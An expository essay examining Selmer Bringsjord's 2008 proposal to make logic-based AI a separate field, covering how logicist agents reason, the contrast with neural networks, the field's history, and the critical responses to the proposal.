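# Selmer Bringsjord's "Logicist Manifesto" and the case for logic-based AI as a separate field

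## What is logic-based AI, and what did the 2008 paper propose?

Logic-based AI, or logicist AI, is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system represents knowledge as formulas in a formal logic and chooses its actions by reasoning over them. In *The logicist manifesto*, Bringsjord (2008) proposed that this branch become a "self-contained field, entirely divorced from paradigms" that still share the AI "umbrella" with it. In the abstract, he names two such paradigms. Connectionism builds intelligence from networks of simple, neuron-like units. The "continuous systems approach," which he does not define there, most likely refers to work that models thinking as quantities changing smoothly over time.

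The paper fills 24 pages of the December 2008 issue of the *Journal of Applied Logic*. Besides the case for separation, Bringsjord promises a self-contained summary of logic-based AI and rebuttals to the objections he expects against his "declaration of independence." The account below takes the proposal from the published abstract, and the workings of logic-based AI mainly from Bringsjord's other writings. It credits each argument to the text that contains it, and may not match the wording or structure of the 2008 paper.

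Bringsjord, a philosopher by training, is a professor at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI), where he directs the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Lab. The lab has run for over two decades, according to RPI's *Selmer Bringsjord* page. Its projects vary widely (some concern machines that reason about ethics), but the tools behind them are "invariably based on reasoning," according to the lab's *Rensselaer Artificial Intelligence and Reasoning Laboratory* page.

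In the philosophy of mathematics, "logicist" refers to Frege and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. AI researchers use the word more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* connect the AI usage with what the logician Alonzo Church called "the logistic method," applied to reasoning in any domain.

### How a logic-based agent works

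John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, gave the core idea of logic-based AI in a draft of *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1990). A program represents information about its problem in a logical language, then infers which actions will achieve its goals. Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu explain this in more detail in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* entry, starting from the notion of a logical system.

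A logical system has an alphabet of symbols and a grammar that determines which strings of symbols count as formulas. Its proof theory gives rules for deriving one formula from others, and its semantics specifies what the world must be like for a formula to be true. Logicians also want to prove theorems about the system as a whole, such as soundness (the rules never lead from truths to a falsehood) and completeness (the rules can derive everything that follows from the premises). The notation Φ ⊢ φ means that the rules lead from the set of formulas Φ to the formula φ, and W ⊨ φ means that φ is true in the world W.

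First-order logic, the standard system, can express statements about all or some objects and their properties. Second-order logic can also generalize over the properties themselves. Modal logics add operators such as "necessarily" or "knows that," and an agent that reasons about other minds needs these or something similar. "Roses are red" is easy to express in first-order logic, but "Person X does not believe that roses are red" is harder, because its truth depends on X's state of mind rather than on the roses.

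Bringsjord defines logic-based AI broadly. He and Govindarajulu allow induction (generalizing from cases) and abduction (inferring the best explanation) as well as deduction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Artificial Intelligence*, they also count "knowledge-based" AI as logicist, arguing that its formalisms are based on logic, even if the formal structure is sometimes hidden to help practitioners without much training in logic. The encyclopedia's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) entry describes how McCarthy's plan to formalize common sense with ideas from philosophical logic was mostly taken up in work on knowledge representation. A separate field defined this way would therefore cover a large existing community, including many people who may never have thought of themselves as logicists.

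The agent itself runs in a cycle. A human designer studies the world, builds a formal model W of it, and writes down an initial set of beliefs, Δ₀, that is true in the model (W ⊨ Δ₀). The agent adjusts these beliefs by some operation A, so that A[Δ₀] = Δ₁. It acts on the world in pursuit of its goals. Then it senses what has changed and receives new percepts, Γ₁, also in the form of formulas. It adjusts again, this time over the old beliefs and the new percepts together:

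A[Δ₁ ∪ Γ₁] = Δ₂

This scheme represents the agent's life as the sequence Δ₀, Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu call their short version of it a "barbaric simplification" because something has to turn raw camera or microphone input into formulas before reasoning can start.

A stock example in AI concerns a bird named Tweety. Suppose the designer gives the agent these starting beliefs:

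- Bird(Tweety)
- ∀x (Bird(x) → Flies(x)), or "all birds fly"
- ∀x (Penguin(x) → ¬Flies(x)), or "no penguin flies"

The agent deduces Flies(Tweety) and adds it, which gives Δ₁. To keep the bird, it puts a lid on the pen. It then looks more closely and receives the percept Penguin(Tweety). If the agent uses only classical deduction, it can now derive both that Tweety flies and that Tweety does not fly, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every formula.

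The trouble comes from monotonicity, the property that if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ {ψ} ⊢ φ for any further premise ψ. New premises can add conclusions but never remove them. Everyday reasoning is nonmonotonic, because people withdraw earlier conclusions when they learn something new. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu give the example of someone at work who believes that their house is still standing, then sees on a screen that a tornado has flattened the neighborhood. The person drops the belief, even though the original grounds for it are all still true.

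Logicists have built several formal versions of it, including circumscription, which McCarthy introduced. The designer replaces "all birds fly" with the rule ∀x (Bird(x) ∧ ¬Abnormal(x) → Flies(x)) and has the agent assume that as few things are abnormal as its other beliefs allow. While the agent knows only that Tweety is a bird, nothing forces it to count Tweety as abnormal, so it concludes that Tweety flies. Once it learns that Tweety is a penguin, it can derive that Tweety does not fly, and its updated beliefs, Δ₂, contain Bird(Tweety), Penguin(Tweety) and ¬Flies(Tweety). Under the new rule, a bird that does not fly must be abnormal, so the agent can no longer conclude that Tweety flies.

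Flies(Tweety) was already in Δ₁, and the adjustment A had to remove it. An operation that only adds deductions could not have done so. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu complain that many people think adjustment can only add deductions, and the Tweety example illustrates why an agent that learns needs to do more than that.

Reasoning also has to produce actions. In one classic method, the term does(a, s) stands for the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. A robot that wants the mail tries to prove that some sequence of actions leads to a situation in which it has the mail, and the proof supplies the sequence. In the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Bringsjord describes how his own plan of this kind failed. His usual route to the mailbox runs under three elms, and one day it was cordoned off because a crew was cutting down one of them. He and Govindarajulu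 reply that the case defeats one planning method in one logical system, and that logic in general may still cope with an uncertain world. They are right that the example does not rule out logic in general, but their reply does not by itself supply a better method.

Speed is another worry. No procedure can decide, for every set of first-order axioms and every formula, whether the formula follows. Researchers partly get around this by "encoding down" to a simpler logic. If a domain contains only the objects a, b and c, then "everything has property F" becomes the conjunction Fa ∧ Fb ∧ Fc. A computer can always settle questions in this form, sometimes very fast.

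Bringsjord and Govindarajulu raise the objection that an outfielder chasing a fly ball could hardly be proving theorems, and they offer two replies that they call "brutally reductionistic." The first is that a complete proof system for first-order logic can simulate anything that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute. The second is that mathematicians can found their subject on logic, so any approach to AI that has a mathematical description also has a logical one. These replies establish that logic could express what the outfielder does, but they give no reason to think that logic is a good way to catch a ball. As more practical evidence, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu cite a Nomad 200 robot that Eyal Amir and Pedrito Maynard-Reid steered around an office by first-order theorem proving, but concede that an office is very different from an outfield.

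### How a neural network differs

A neural network contains no formulas of this kind. It consists of units joined by links, and each link has a number attached, its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight on its link and adds up the results. It then applies an activation function g to the total:

aᵢ = g(Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ aⱼ)

Here aⱼ is the output of unit j and Wⱼᵢ is the weight on the link from j to i. In the simplest case, g is a step function, so the unit outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

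As an invented example, suppose a unit in a neural network should output 1 for animals that fly. It has a weight of 0.8 on "has feathers," 0.6 on "has wings" and −1.0 on "swims underwater," with a threshold of 1. A sparrow scores 1.4, so the unit outputs 1, while a penguin scores 0.4, so it outputs 0. The network classifies the penguin correctly, but it has no single item meaning "penguins do not fly" that a person could read, delete or use as a premise in a proof. In a real network, a training procedure sets the weights from examples, and there are far too many to inspect one by one.

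The advantage of training on examples is that nobody has to write the knowledge down. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu give the example of recognizing handwritten digits. Few people would want to define the shape of a handwritten 7 in first-order logic, but researchers have a database of 60,000 labeled digits. Neural networks trained on such examples were the best method in a 2016 ranking that Bringsjord and Govindarajulu cite.

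The logicist has an easier time with correction. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu tried GloVe, a system that learns from large amounts of text to represent each word as a list of numbers, and found that it gave quite dissimilar lists to "paris" and "Paris." A person who made that mistake would need to be told only once, whereas GloVe needed a long retraining on much more text. The contrast is less stark today than when they were writing in 2018, because a user can correct a language model in conversation and the model can apply the correction from then on, although its weights don't change.

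The main Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also argues that if non-logicist AI simply rejects everything distinctive of logicist AI, its agents cannot be said to know anything, because they contain no declarative statements. This argument depends on a definition of knowledge that many philosophers accept but connectionists have good reason to dispute.

### From the 1956 workshop to AI@50

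Logic had a strong position when AI began. The field dates its start to a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. John McCarthy recalls in *The Dartmouth Workshop* that he organized it with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. At the workshop, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented Logic Theorist, a program that proved elementary theorems from Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. One was the law of contraposition, by which "if p then q" implies "if not q, then not p." Bringsjord and Govindarajulu regard the program, together with McCarthy's own leanings, as the start of an AI dominated by logic.

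Neural networks also existed early on, but most researchers dropped them after Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. The book showed, for instance, that a perceptron, a very simple network, cannot learn the "exclusive or" function (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). Many researchers and sponsors thought this applied to neural networks in general, although Minsky and Papert had analyzed only very limited ones. As late as 1985, Eugene Charniak and Drew McDermott's 710-page introduction to AI used first-order logic throughout, even to represent bowling balls in the chapter on vision, and the word "neural" did not appear in its index.

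The revival came almost at once. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu date it to 1986, when David Rumelhart and James McClelland published *Parallel Distributed Processing*. The revival was driven by backpropagation, a method that works backward from a network's errors to adjust the weights in every layer. McCarthy compared the new situation to two horses in a race. Probabilistic methods were also gaining ground, and by 1993 Charniak had switched from translating English into first-order logic to purely statistical language processing.

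The logicist and statistical camps met in July 2006 at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth for the workshop's fiftieth anniversary. Charniak gave a talk titled "Why Natural Language Processing is Now Statistical Natural Language Processing." According to Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, he declared logicist AI moribund (their paraphrase) and the statistical approach the only promising one for the next 50 years, while McCarthy and others defended logic. They call this clash the main source of debate at the conference, though Bringsjord was himself on the logicist side. Speakers also disagreed about whether AI should imitate human psychology and how much neural networks could achieve, among other things.

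Bringsjord spoke the next day, July 15. The printed program lists his talk, "The Logicist Manifesto," in an afternoon session of selected submitted papers (Dartmouth College, 2006). He must therefore have submitted a paper under that title before Charniak gave his talk, and he had been committed to logicist AI for much longer, having published *In Defense of Hyper-Logicist AI* with Michael Zenzen in 1991. The debate at Dartmouth may still have influenced the version published in 2008, but the abstract does not mention it. Bringsjord also does not include statistical language processing in the two paradigms he names there, although he introduces them with "such as," so the list may not be complete.

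## Do the reasons for a separate field hold up?

Logicists make two other claims that are easy to confuse with Bringsjord's proposal: that logic is a good basis for AI and, more strongly, that logic is sufficient for all of AI, including perception and movement. Neither implies that logic-based AI should be its own field.

Even if logic is a good basis for AI, other bases may be good too, and one field can hold several good methods. If logic is sufficient for everything, logicists have a claim to the whole of AI, and it would be odd for them to leave. Nils Nilsson, a leading logicist, came close to making that claim in a presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Under his "propositional doctrine," AI is the study of how to represent knowledge in a logic-like formalism and manipulate it by logical rules. Pentland and Fischler, in *A More Rational View of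 Logic*, replied that this was "far too extreme" and called its supporters "logic imperialists." Nilsson's definition would have excluded much other work from AI, whereas Bringsjord would make logic-based AI a separate field.

A logicist who argues for a separate field needs a further premise about methods, goals or institutions. The premise might be that the two sides' methods have so little in common that neither learns from the other, that the sides have different goals, or that shared funders and journals treat the weaker side badly.

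History gives the premise about institutions some support. In their notes for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu write that AI has always been at the mercy of US defense funding, and that funders held back money for neural networks after Minsky and Papert criticized them. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admits that there was some hostility behind that criticism, which came partly from his belief that connectionist projects were wasting money and effort. Logicists could reasonably fear the same treatment once they were in the minority. But this fear would give any minority a reason to leave, whatever the merits of its methods, and a group that left might also lose access to money meant for AI.

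Bringsjord used to admire logic without calling for a separate field. In *Logic and Artificial Intelligence: Divorced, Still Married, Separated ...?*, a 1998 review of six books, he and David Ferrucci concluded that logic and AI "still enjoy matrimonial bliss." They predicted that only the "future robotic offspring" of logic and AI, and not those of connectionist AI, would mark real progress. Strictly speaking, this is consistent with the 2008 paper, which proposes separating logic-based AI from its rivals, not logic from AI. An article from the early 1990s, *Is the connectionist-logicist clash one of AI's wonderful red herrings?*, is harder to reconcile with the 2008 paper, because in it Bringsjord found that the clash seems to be "a mirage."

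### The argument from knowledge

According to an argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, agents without declarative statements know nothing. If that is right, only logicists are trying to build machines that know things, which could be a difference in goals between logic-based AI and the rest of AI.

However, what an agent knows is a separate matter from what it contains. "The dog knows that its dinner is in the bowl" reports a declarative statement, but few people think the dog has stored a formula. McCarthy did not think that machines needed formulas to have beliefs, either. In the version of his article on mathematical logic that the journal *Daedalus* published in 1988, he describes machines that use no logical sentences and says it is often appropriate to ascribe beliefs to them anyway. On his account, a thermostat turns on the cooling because it believes that the room is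 too hot. This is belief rather than knowledge, but if beliefs do not require stored sentences, the argument needs a separate reason why knowledge does.

A formula in a machine's memory that reads "all boxes are green" also doesn't by itself justify the claim that the machine believes it. Nilsson himself made this point, in a passage that Lawrence Birnbaum (1991) quotes in *Rigor mortis*, his reply to Nilsson.

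The argument also fails to separate logicists from researchers in probabilistic AI, so at most it separates them from connectionists. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu class probabilistic AI as non-logicist, but they explain in the same entry that probability theory attaches degrees of belief to declarative statements. In their example, a murder investigation starts with a probability of 0.2 that a Mr. Barolo is guilty, and "Barolo is guilty" is as declarative as any statement in first-order logic.

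Logicists do have a practical advantage. In *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, the text of a 1988 lecture, McCarthy (1992) says that when facts are expressed in logic, a machine can learn them independently of one another and of their eventual use. In *Daedalus* he compared the existing ways of teaching programs to "education by brain surgery." That is a good reason to use logic, but it doesn't settle whether the people who use it should form their own field.

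### Can everything be reduced to logic?

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's two "brutally reductionistic" replies about the outfielder are also arguments that logic is sufficient for all of AI. First-order proofs can simulate a Turing machine. For example, if the machine has the rule "in state 1, reading a 0, move right and go into state 2," a logician can write the rule as a formula: for every time t, if the machine is in state 1 and reads a 0 at t, then at t + 1 it is in state 2 and one square to the right. With similar formulas for the other rules and the starting tape, one can prove each step of the computation. The machine halts exactly when the formulas imply that it halts.

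The other argument relies on the logical foundations of mathematics. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu support it by citing Mizar, a project that had verified around 50,000 theorems by machine.

Both arguments are too broad, because they would also make neural networks logic-based. The equation for a unit in a network is ordinary mathematics, and a program that runs the network is an ordinary computation. Connectionism would then be a branch of logic-based AI, and logicists would have no other approach to separate from.

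The reduction also works in the other direction. Bringsjord and Zenzen wrote in 1991 that there is a Turing machine for every neural network and, if networks can be of any type or complexity, a network for every Turing machine. They concluded that "neural nets are just Turing machines," but a connectionist could use the same reasoning to conclude that theorem provers are just neural nets.

Bringsjord and Zenzen used the equivalence against fellow logicists. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued that psychology needs symbols, because people who understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John." Bringsjord and Zenzen replied that neural networks should soon be very good at such things. They were right, although this became obvious only about three decades later, with the arrival of large language models.

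Papert thought both camps were confusing levels of explanation. Even if one mechanism underlies everything, it does not explain everything built on it, just as a biologist who knew how life began would not thereby know what a tiger looks like. A simulation in first-order logic may likewise be possible but useless for understanding or building a particular system.

Logicists therefore have to choose what they mean by "logic." In a broad sense, as Birnbaum notes, any computational scheme for representing knowledge and reasoning could count as logic, "even connectionism." Logic in this sense may well be sufficient for AI, but it leaves no rival approaches for a new field to separate from. In a narrow sense, an agent must actually store formulas and reason over them. This definition distinguishes the new field from the rest of AI, but the reductions no longer show that the field's methods can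 do everything.

Even the narrow border is blurry. McCarthy distinguished four levels at which programs use logic:

- Some programs contain no logical sentences.
- Expert systems store facts as sentences but often reach conclusions by special-purpose rules.
- Some programs use first-order deduction, but with axioms that are true only in a narrow domain.
- The fourth level, which was still a goal, is to store general facts that any program can use.

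If logic-based AI became a separate field, its researchers would have to decide whether expert systems belong in it. Bringsjord would probably include them, since his broad definition counts knowledge-based AI as logicist.

### Hyper-logicism

Bringsjord and Zenzen held a much more extreme position in their 1991 paper. They called it "hyper-logicism," and it combines three theses:

- Persons are Turing machines.
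- AI can produce a robotic person whose deliberations, hopes and fears are all about propositions that it represents as formulas.
- None of this person's mental processing need involve sub-symbolic encodings that the logical system cannot represent.

Less extreme logicists, such as Fodor, accepted that a robot would need non-symbolic parts, called transducers, to connect its symbols with the world. On their view, connectionists could work separately and supply these parts later. Hyper-logicists do without transducers. This would strongly support separation, because logicists who need nothing from connectionists lose little by leaving.

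Bringsjord and Zenzen say that both sides in the debate already assume that agents are computational, so they do not try to prove that persons are Turing machines. They support the thesis about formulas with an analogy from the history of geometry. Mathematicians tried on and off for 2,000 years to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other postulates. In the 19th century they worked out geometries without it, and Einstein later used one in his theory of gravitation. Bringsjord and Zenzen suggest that the results of experiments in which people reason badly with logic may be similarly "local." Other minds might be able to handle 17 nested quantifiers ("for every x there is a y such that..."), which humans cannot.

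This is a fair warning against treating human psychology as a limit on all possible minds. But it gives no reason to expect that anyone can build a mind outside that limit, and Bringsjord and Zenzen themselves say that logicians may have to work for centuries.

Bringsjord and Zenzen support the thesis about sub-symbolic processing with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In 2047, a scientist removes the brain of a newborn named Sue and puts it in a vat. Electrodes supply all the signals her senses would have supplied, so what she "sees" is as vivid as what anyone else sees. They conclude that an agent with no sensors and no sub-symbolic processing is possible, and that AI could build one.

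The example does not show that much. Sue has lost her eyes and ears, but her brain still receives the kind of signals that sense organs send. Cutting her off from the world does not turn her neurons into formulas. Bringsjord and Zenzen also allow their robot a keyboard "or some such device," so that people can give it problems in economics, for instance, but then somebody else has to represent the economy in symbols.

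Bringsjord later took a milder view. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Govindarajulu accept that transducers may be part of a logicist agent. They also write that, for engineers, combining logical, probabilistic and neural techniques makes "irresistibly good sense." This undercuts the idea that logicists need nothing from other researchers, but logic-based AI could still be a separate field, just as aerodynamics and materials science are separate fields even though aircraft designers use both. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also describe a deep theoretical integration of the paradigms as only a future possibility.

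### Uncertainty and the blocked path

If logic can't cope with an uncertain world, a field that relies on logic alone is in trouble. Bringsjord's failed trip to the mailbox is a good test. Let s₁ be the situation in which he is in his study. A robot in his place would try to prove:

∃x₁, …, xₙ HaveMail(does(xₙ, … does(x₁, s₁) …))

This means that some sequence of actions gets the mail. Here the sequence is to leave the house, walk halfway down the driveway, cut across the grass under the elms, open the mailbox and so on.

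When the tree crew blocked the path, the reasoning in the proof was still valid, but one premise failed, roughly that walking under the elms leads to the mailbox. Bringsjord was by then standing just short of the elms, so he needed a new proof that started from there and included a detour. The designer could add "unless a tree crew is in the way" to the premise, but this would help only with tree crews, and as acknowledged in the notes, infinitely many other things could have ruined the plan.

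Bringsjord and Govindarajulu reply that only one approach, known as Green's method, fails here, and only in first-order logic. Bringsjord and Zenzen made a similar argument in 1991, comparing critics who attack first-order logic to someone who attacks physics because Euclid's geometry fails. The comparison is reasonable, but there are infinitely many logics, including ones that nobody has invented yet. If a logicist can always appeal to another one, no failure will count against logicism, so the reply needs an actual logic that does better.

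Nonmonotonic logic is one candidate. In McCarthy's example, someone wants to cross a river in a boat, but the boat might leak or have no oars, or a fence might run down the middle of the river. With circumscription, a program can assume there are no such obstacles until it learns of one. Bringsjord's robot could likewise assume the path is clear, drop the assumption when it sees the cordon, and plan again.

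Circumscription has its own difficulties. In the "Yale shooting problem," someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at Fred. The program should conclude that Fred dies. But if it only minimizes the number of abnormal changes, it also allows a story in which the gun becomes unloaded for no reason during the wait and Fred survives. Drew McDermott, Charniak's co-author on the 1985 textbook, devised the problem as a challenge after becoming discouraged about logic in AI. Vladimir Lifschitz found a formalization that gives the right answer, although McCarthy expected it to need more work. Birnbaum thought the problem was a bad sign for large systems, because if researchers struggle to work out what three or four beliefs imply under circumscription, they have little hope of doing so for a large knowledge base.

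Bringsjord and colleagues have since offered a more constructive answer than pointing out that other logics exist. *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* (2024) introduces logics that use degrees of likelihood and in which the prevailing argument can change over time. Its three case studies include the Monty Hall problem (a probability puzzle about a game show) and simulations that involve a robot called PERI.2. However, three case studies cover very little of what can go wrong on the way to a mailbox.

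### Speed and the outfielder

The outfielder chasing a fly ball raises a different problem, because theorem proving may be too slow. Besides the reductions, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu mention a method that Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling described in 1986. A designer uses logic in advance to specify a finite state machine, a device with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. The robot then runs this machine, which reacts quickly because it doesn't have to prove anything.

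The method may well solve the speed problem, but Bringsjord and Govindarajulu concede that the finished machine contains no logic "in the traditional sense." *The Role of Logic in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey from the research institute SRI, distinguishes between using logic to analyze a system, to represent knowledge and reason with it, and as a programming language. In Rosenschein and Kaelbling's method, the designer uses logic, but the robot does not reason in it. A connectionist could accept this use of logic in design without becoming a logicist.

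Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also put some hope in faster theorem provers. They call the increase in speed "breathtaking" and know of no reason it could not continue until a machine can catch a fly ball by logic alone. But the machine would also need a steady supply of formulas describing where the ball is, and producing those from camera images is the sort of job neural networks excel at.

### Can researchers study knowledge apart from its use?

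Birnbaum credits logicists with focusing attention on the content of knowledge and leading the fight for declarative representation. But he objects that they want to specify knowledge without regard to how anyone will use it, which is close to what McCarthy considered the main advantage of logic.

Birnbaum's best evidence comes from QA3, an early program in which Cordell Green applied theorem proving to planning and to writing programs. On harder problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, QA3 could find a solution only if Green formulated the axioms in the right way. Two sets of axioms can have the same logical consequences, yet a program may be able to find the consequence it needs with only one of them. Birnbaum still thinks the same knowledge can serve many uses, but that researchers have to refine the knowledge and the programs together, on real tasks.

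A self-contained logicist field could make this harder, since it would be further from the people who work on vision, learning and robots. It might also drift toward pure logic. Birnbaum tells of an AI researcher who thought Herbrand's theorem, a technical result about first-order logic, was one of the most important things to teach in a one-semester introduction to AI. McCarthy had seen something similar in the 1950s, when he and Shannon collected papers for a volume called *Automata Studies*. Too many were about the mathematics of automata and had little to do with making them intelligent. He chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to keep people focused on the long-term goal. Bringsjord's field would presumably keep "AI" in its name, but its members would have fewer occasions to compare their progress with anyone else's.

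On the other hand, separation would remove one of Birnbaum's objections. He complains that logicists treat logic as the universal framework for AI, so that anything that doesn't fit, such as visual perception or emotion, no longer counts as AI. He calls this a "political" proposition rather than a scientific one. Logicists with their own field would not need to say what counts as AI for everyone else. But they would still be defining a field by its method, and both fields would work on problems such as planning.

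### One enterprise or two?

Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, rejected the idea that symbolic AI and neural networks are in conflict. He called them "parts of the very same enterprise" and wrote that asking which is best is "simply a wrong question." Symbolic systems did well in narrow domains but broke down when they met exceptions, which is why robots could assemble machinery in factories but could not help with housework. Neural networks were good at recognizing patterns but bad at parsing sentences and reasoning about goals.

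Minsky thought that a mind needs several kinds of representation at once. Someone who hears "Mary gave Jack the book" may picture the scene, imagine the feel of handing something over, recall how giving usually goes, and guess at Mary's motives. When one kind of representation fails, the mind can switch to another. If he was right, how these representations work together is a central problem for AI, and a field that dealt only with logic would leave that problem to other fields.

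Some of this is out of date. Neural networks now parse sentences very well, so their need for symbolic systems is less obvious than it was in 1990. But this doesn't give logicists a reason to separate, because logic-based systems still need a way to turn raw perception into formulas.

McCarthy was as committed to logic as anyone, but he still placed it within a common project. In his 1988 lecture, he described three ways of pursuing the goal of AI: imitating the nervous system, studying human psychology, and understanding the common-sense world in which people pursue their goals. He preferred the third and thought it had been the most successful so far. His image of logicists and connectionists as two horses in a race fits this view, since the two groups can work separately and compete while pursuing the same goal.

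McCarthy's picture allows for separate research groups and even separate conferences. It does not support a field "entirely divorced" from the others unless logicists have a goal that their rivals do not share. Building machines whose reasoning people can check line by line might be such a goal. But none of the arguments above establishes that it is, and a logicist could pursue it without leaving AI.

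## How was the proposal received, and did the fields separate?

The 2008 paper drew very little direct reaction. At least some of its citations appear to come from Bringsjord's own later work, and nobody seems to have published a reply devoted to it. The lack of reaction is weak evidence about the quality of the argument, because the paper appeared in a logic journal, where many readers probably favored logic already, and connectionists had little reason to answer someone who wanted to leave the field. Still, there is no sign that other logicists took up Bringsjord's call for a new field.

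The nearest published debate came ten years later, in the American Philosophical Association's newsletter *Philosophy and Computers* (2018). It concerns the nature of computer science, and none of the three participants cites the 2008 paper, but it tests how far Bringsjord's view of logic persuades people who know the subject well.

### Is computation only reasoning?

Bringsjord was commenting on a draft textbook of nearly 1,000 pages by William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo. Rapaport defines computer science as the study of what people can solve, accomplish or understand using a tiny language. The language has two nouns (0 and 1), three verbs (move, print and halt) and three grammar rules (sequence, selection and repetition). Bringsjord calls this definition "ferociously biased in the procedural direction." He regards computation as "a proper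 part of reasoning and nothing more," and thinks philosophers in particular should learn it that way.

His main example is logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer deduces answers from them. Suppose a program in Prolog, the best-known language of this kind, contains the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cal's parent, along with two rules:

- X is an ancestor of Z if X is a parent of Z.
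- X is an ancestor of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is an ancestor of Z.

If a user asks whether Ann is an ancestor of Cal, Prolog deduces that she is. The programmer has described what an ancestor is but given no instructions for finding one. Bringsjord adds that people who do write instructions must still reason to show that their program is correct, and he asks, "Why not simply start and end with reasoning?"

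Rapaport (2018), in *Comments on Bringsjord's "Logicist Remarks"*, objects only to the words "and nothing more." He agrees that one can study computation as part of logic, but says one can equally well study it as a set of procedures. Mathematicians have several equivalent definitions of computation, and some are more illuminating than others for a given purpose. Gödel, for instance, found Turing's machines more convincing as an account of computability than his own recursive functions.

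Robin Hill, a former student of Rapaport's who teaches at the University of Wyoming, interviewed him for the same issue. She was less willing to compromise and argued that the sequence of steps matters even in logic programming. The ancestor program supports her argument. Swapping the two conditions in its second rule, so that it reads "if Y is an ancestor of Z and X is a parent of Y," makes no logical difference, but Prolog tries conditions in the order they are written. Asked whether Cal is an ancestor of Ann, the original program looks for a child of Cal, finds none and answers no. The new version starts by looking for an ancestor of Ann, which leads it to apply the same rule and look for an ancestor of Ann again, and so on forever. A programmer who considered only the logic of the rules would not foresee this problem.

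Hill also claimed that an algorithm is essentially a set of commands, so a purely declarative definition does not count as one. Rapaport disagreed because programmers can also write standard algorithms, such as binary search, in Prolog. He preferred to encourage many approaches.

Rapaport also told a story that helps explain why both views are useful. His wife had opened a restaurant and given him written instructions for the morning paperwork and banking. The instructions had gaps, and to fill them he felt he needed to know the purpose of each task. He concluded that with a complete algorithm he would not have needed to know why he was doing anything. A logicist could reply that filling the gaps is the interesting part, and that it looks a lot like reasoning from goals to actions.

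Bringsjord also claims, with the word "proper," that logic is larger than computation. He says that some reasoning in infinitary logics, which allow infinitely long formulas and proofs, is beyond any Turing machine. Rapaport thinks the only interesting forms of such super-Turing computation are those that Turing could model with "oracle machines," which consult an outside source for answers they cannot compute. Whoever is right, the extra power doesn't help a logic-based agent that has to run on an ordinary computer.

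If Rapaport is right that logic and procedures are equivalent, the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience, so it makes sense to teach both, and the difference is a poor reason to divide the field.

### Did Bringsjord change his mind?

In the same year as the exchange, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu published a version of their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry in which they see "irresistibly good sense" in combining logical, probabilistic and neural techniques. They consider it a "virtual certainty" that engineers will build applications from all three. One of their examples is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a top Go player in 2016. It searches possible sequences of moves, using two neural networks to help evaluate positions and predict how an expert would play.

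Engineers could do this even if the fields were separate. But the entry describes logic-based AI as "only part of AI" and says "AI now moves forward, armed with this fundamental triad," which is strange coming from someone who still thinks one member of the triad should be a separate field. The best defense of Bringsjord's consistency is that an encyclopedia entry has to describe the field as it is, and that he wrote this one with a co-author.

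In *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve*, a 2022 Mind Matters News interview, Bringsjord divides AI by level of ability, not by method as in the earlier divorce. "Shallow AI" covers any function with "a smidgen of intelligence," even at the level of an insect, and "real AI" is AI at the human level or above. By these definitions, a theorem prover that can do only simple exercises would be shallow AI, and a neural network that matched people in every ability would be real AI. Bringsjord does say that shallow AI increasingly takes the form of machine learning, which he expects to reach a dead end.

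Bringsjord does not expect logic to get machines to the human level either. He says that nobody knows how to describe much of what is remarkable about the mind mathematically, and that some of what the mind does is not algorithmic. These objections apply to any computer program. Rapaport's *Will AI Succeed?* (2022) is a draft of the "Yes" side of a planned debate book in which Bringsjord was to argue "No." Rapaport defines AI as the branch of computer science that investigates how much of cognition is computable. Under this definition, AI is a single field united by that question, which logicists and connectionists can both work on.

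Some of Bringsjord's claims in the interview have aged badly. He imagined one person with three apples and another with five, and said machines had "no chance" of working out how many more they need to reach the seventh prime number and explaining why. The answer is nine, and language models now handle such questions easily. He also challenged anyone who thinks mathematical work is algorithmic to produce an AI that makes meaningful contributions to the formal sciences, which he said had "never happened."

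### What other logicists did

Researchers in knowledge representation and reasoning were the obvious candidates to join a separate field, because they work with explicit, declarative statements and have their own conference series. In July 2022, a group of them met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science center in Germany, to assess the state of their subject. In the resulting manifesto, *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues (2023) call their subject "a field of Artificial Intelligence" and want a "synergistic relationship" with AI's other subareas. They were more concerned about falling behind the rest of AI than about separating from it, and they admit that progress in their area has not kept pace with machine learning, which now dominates both AI research and the public's idea of it.

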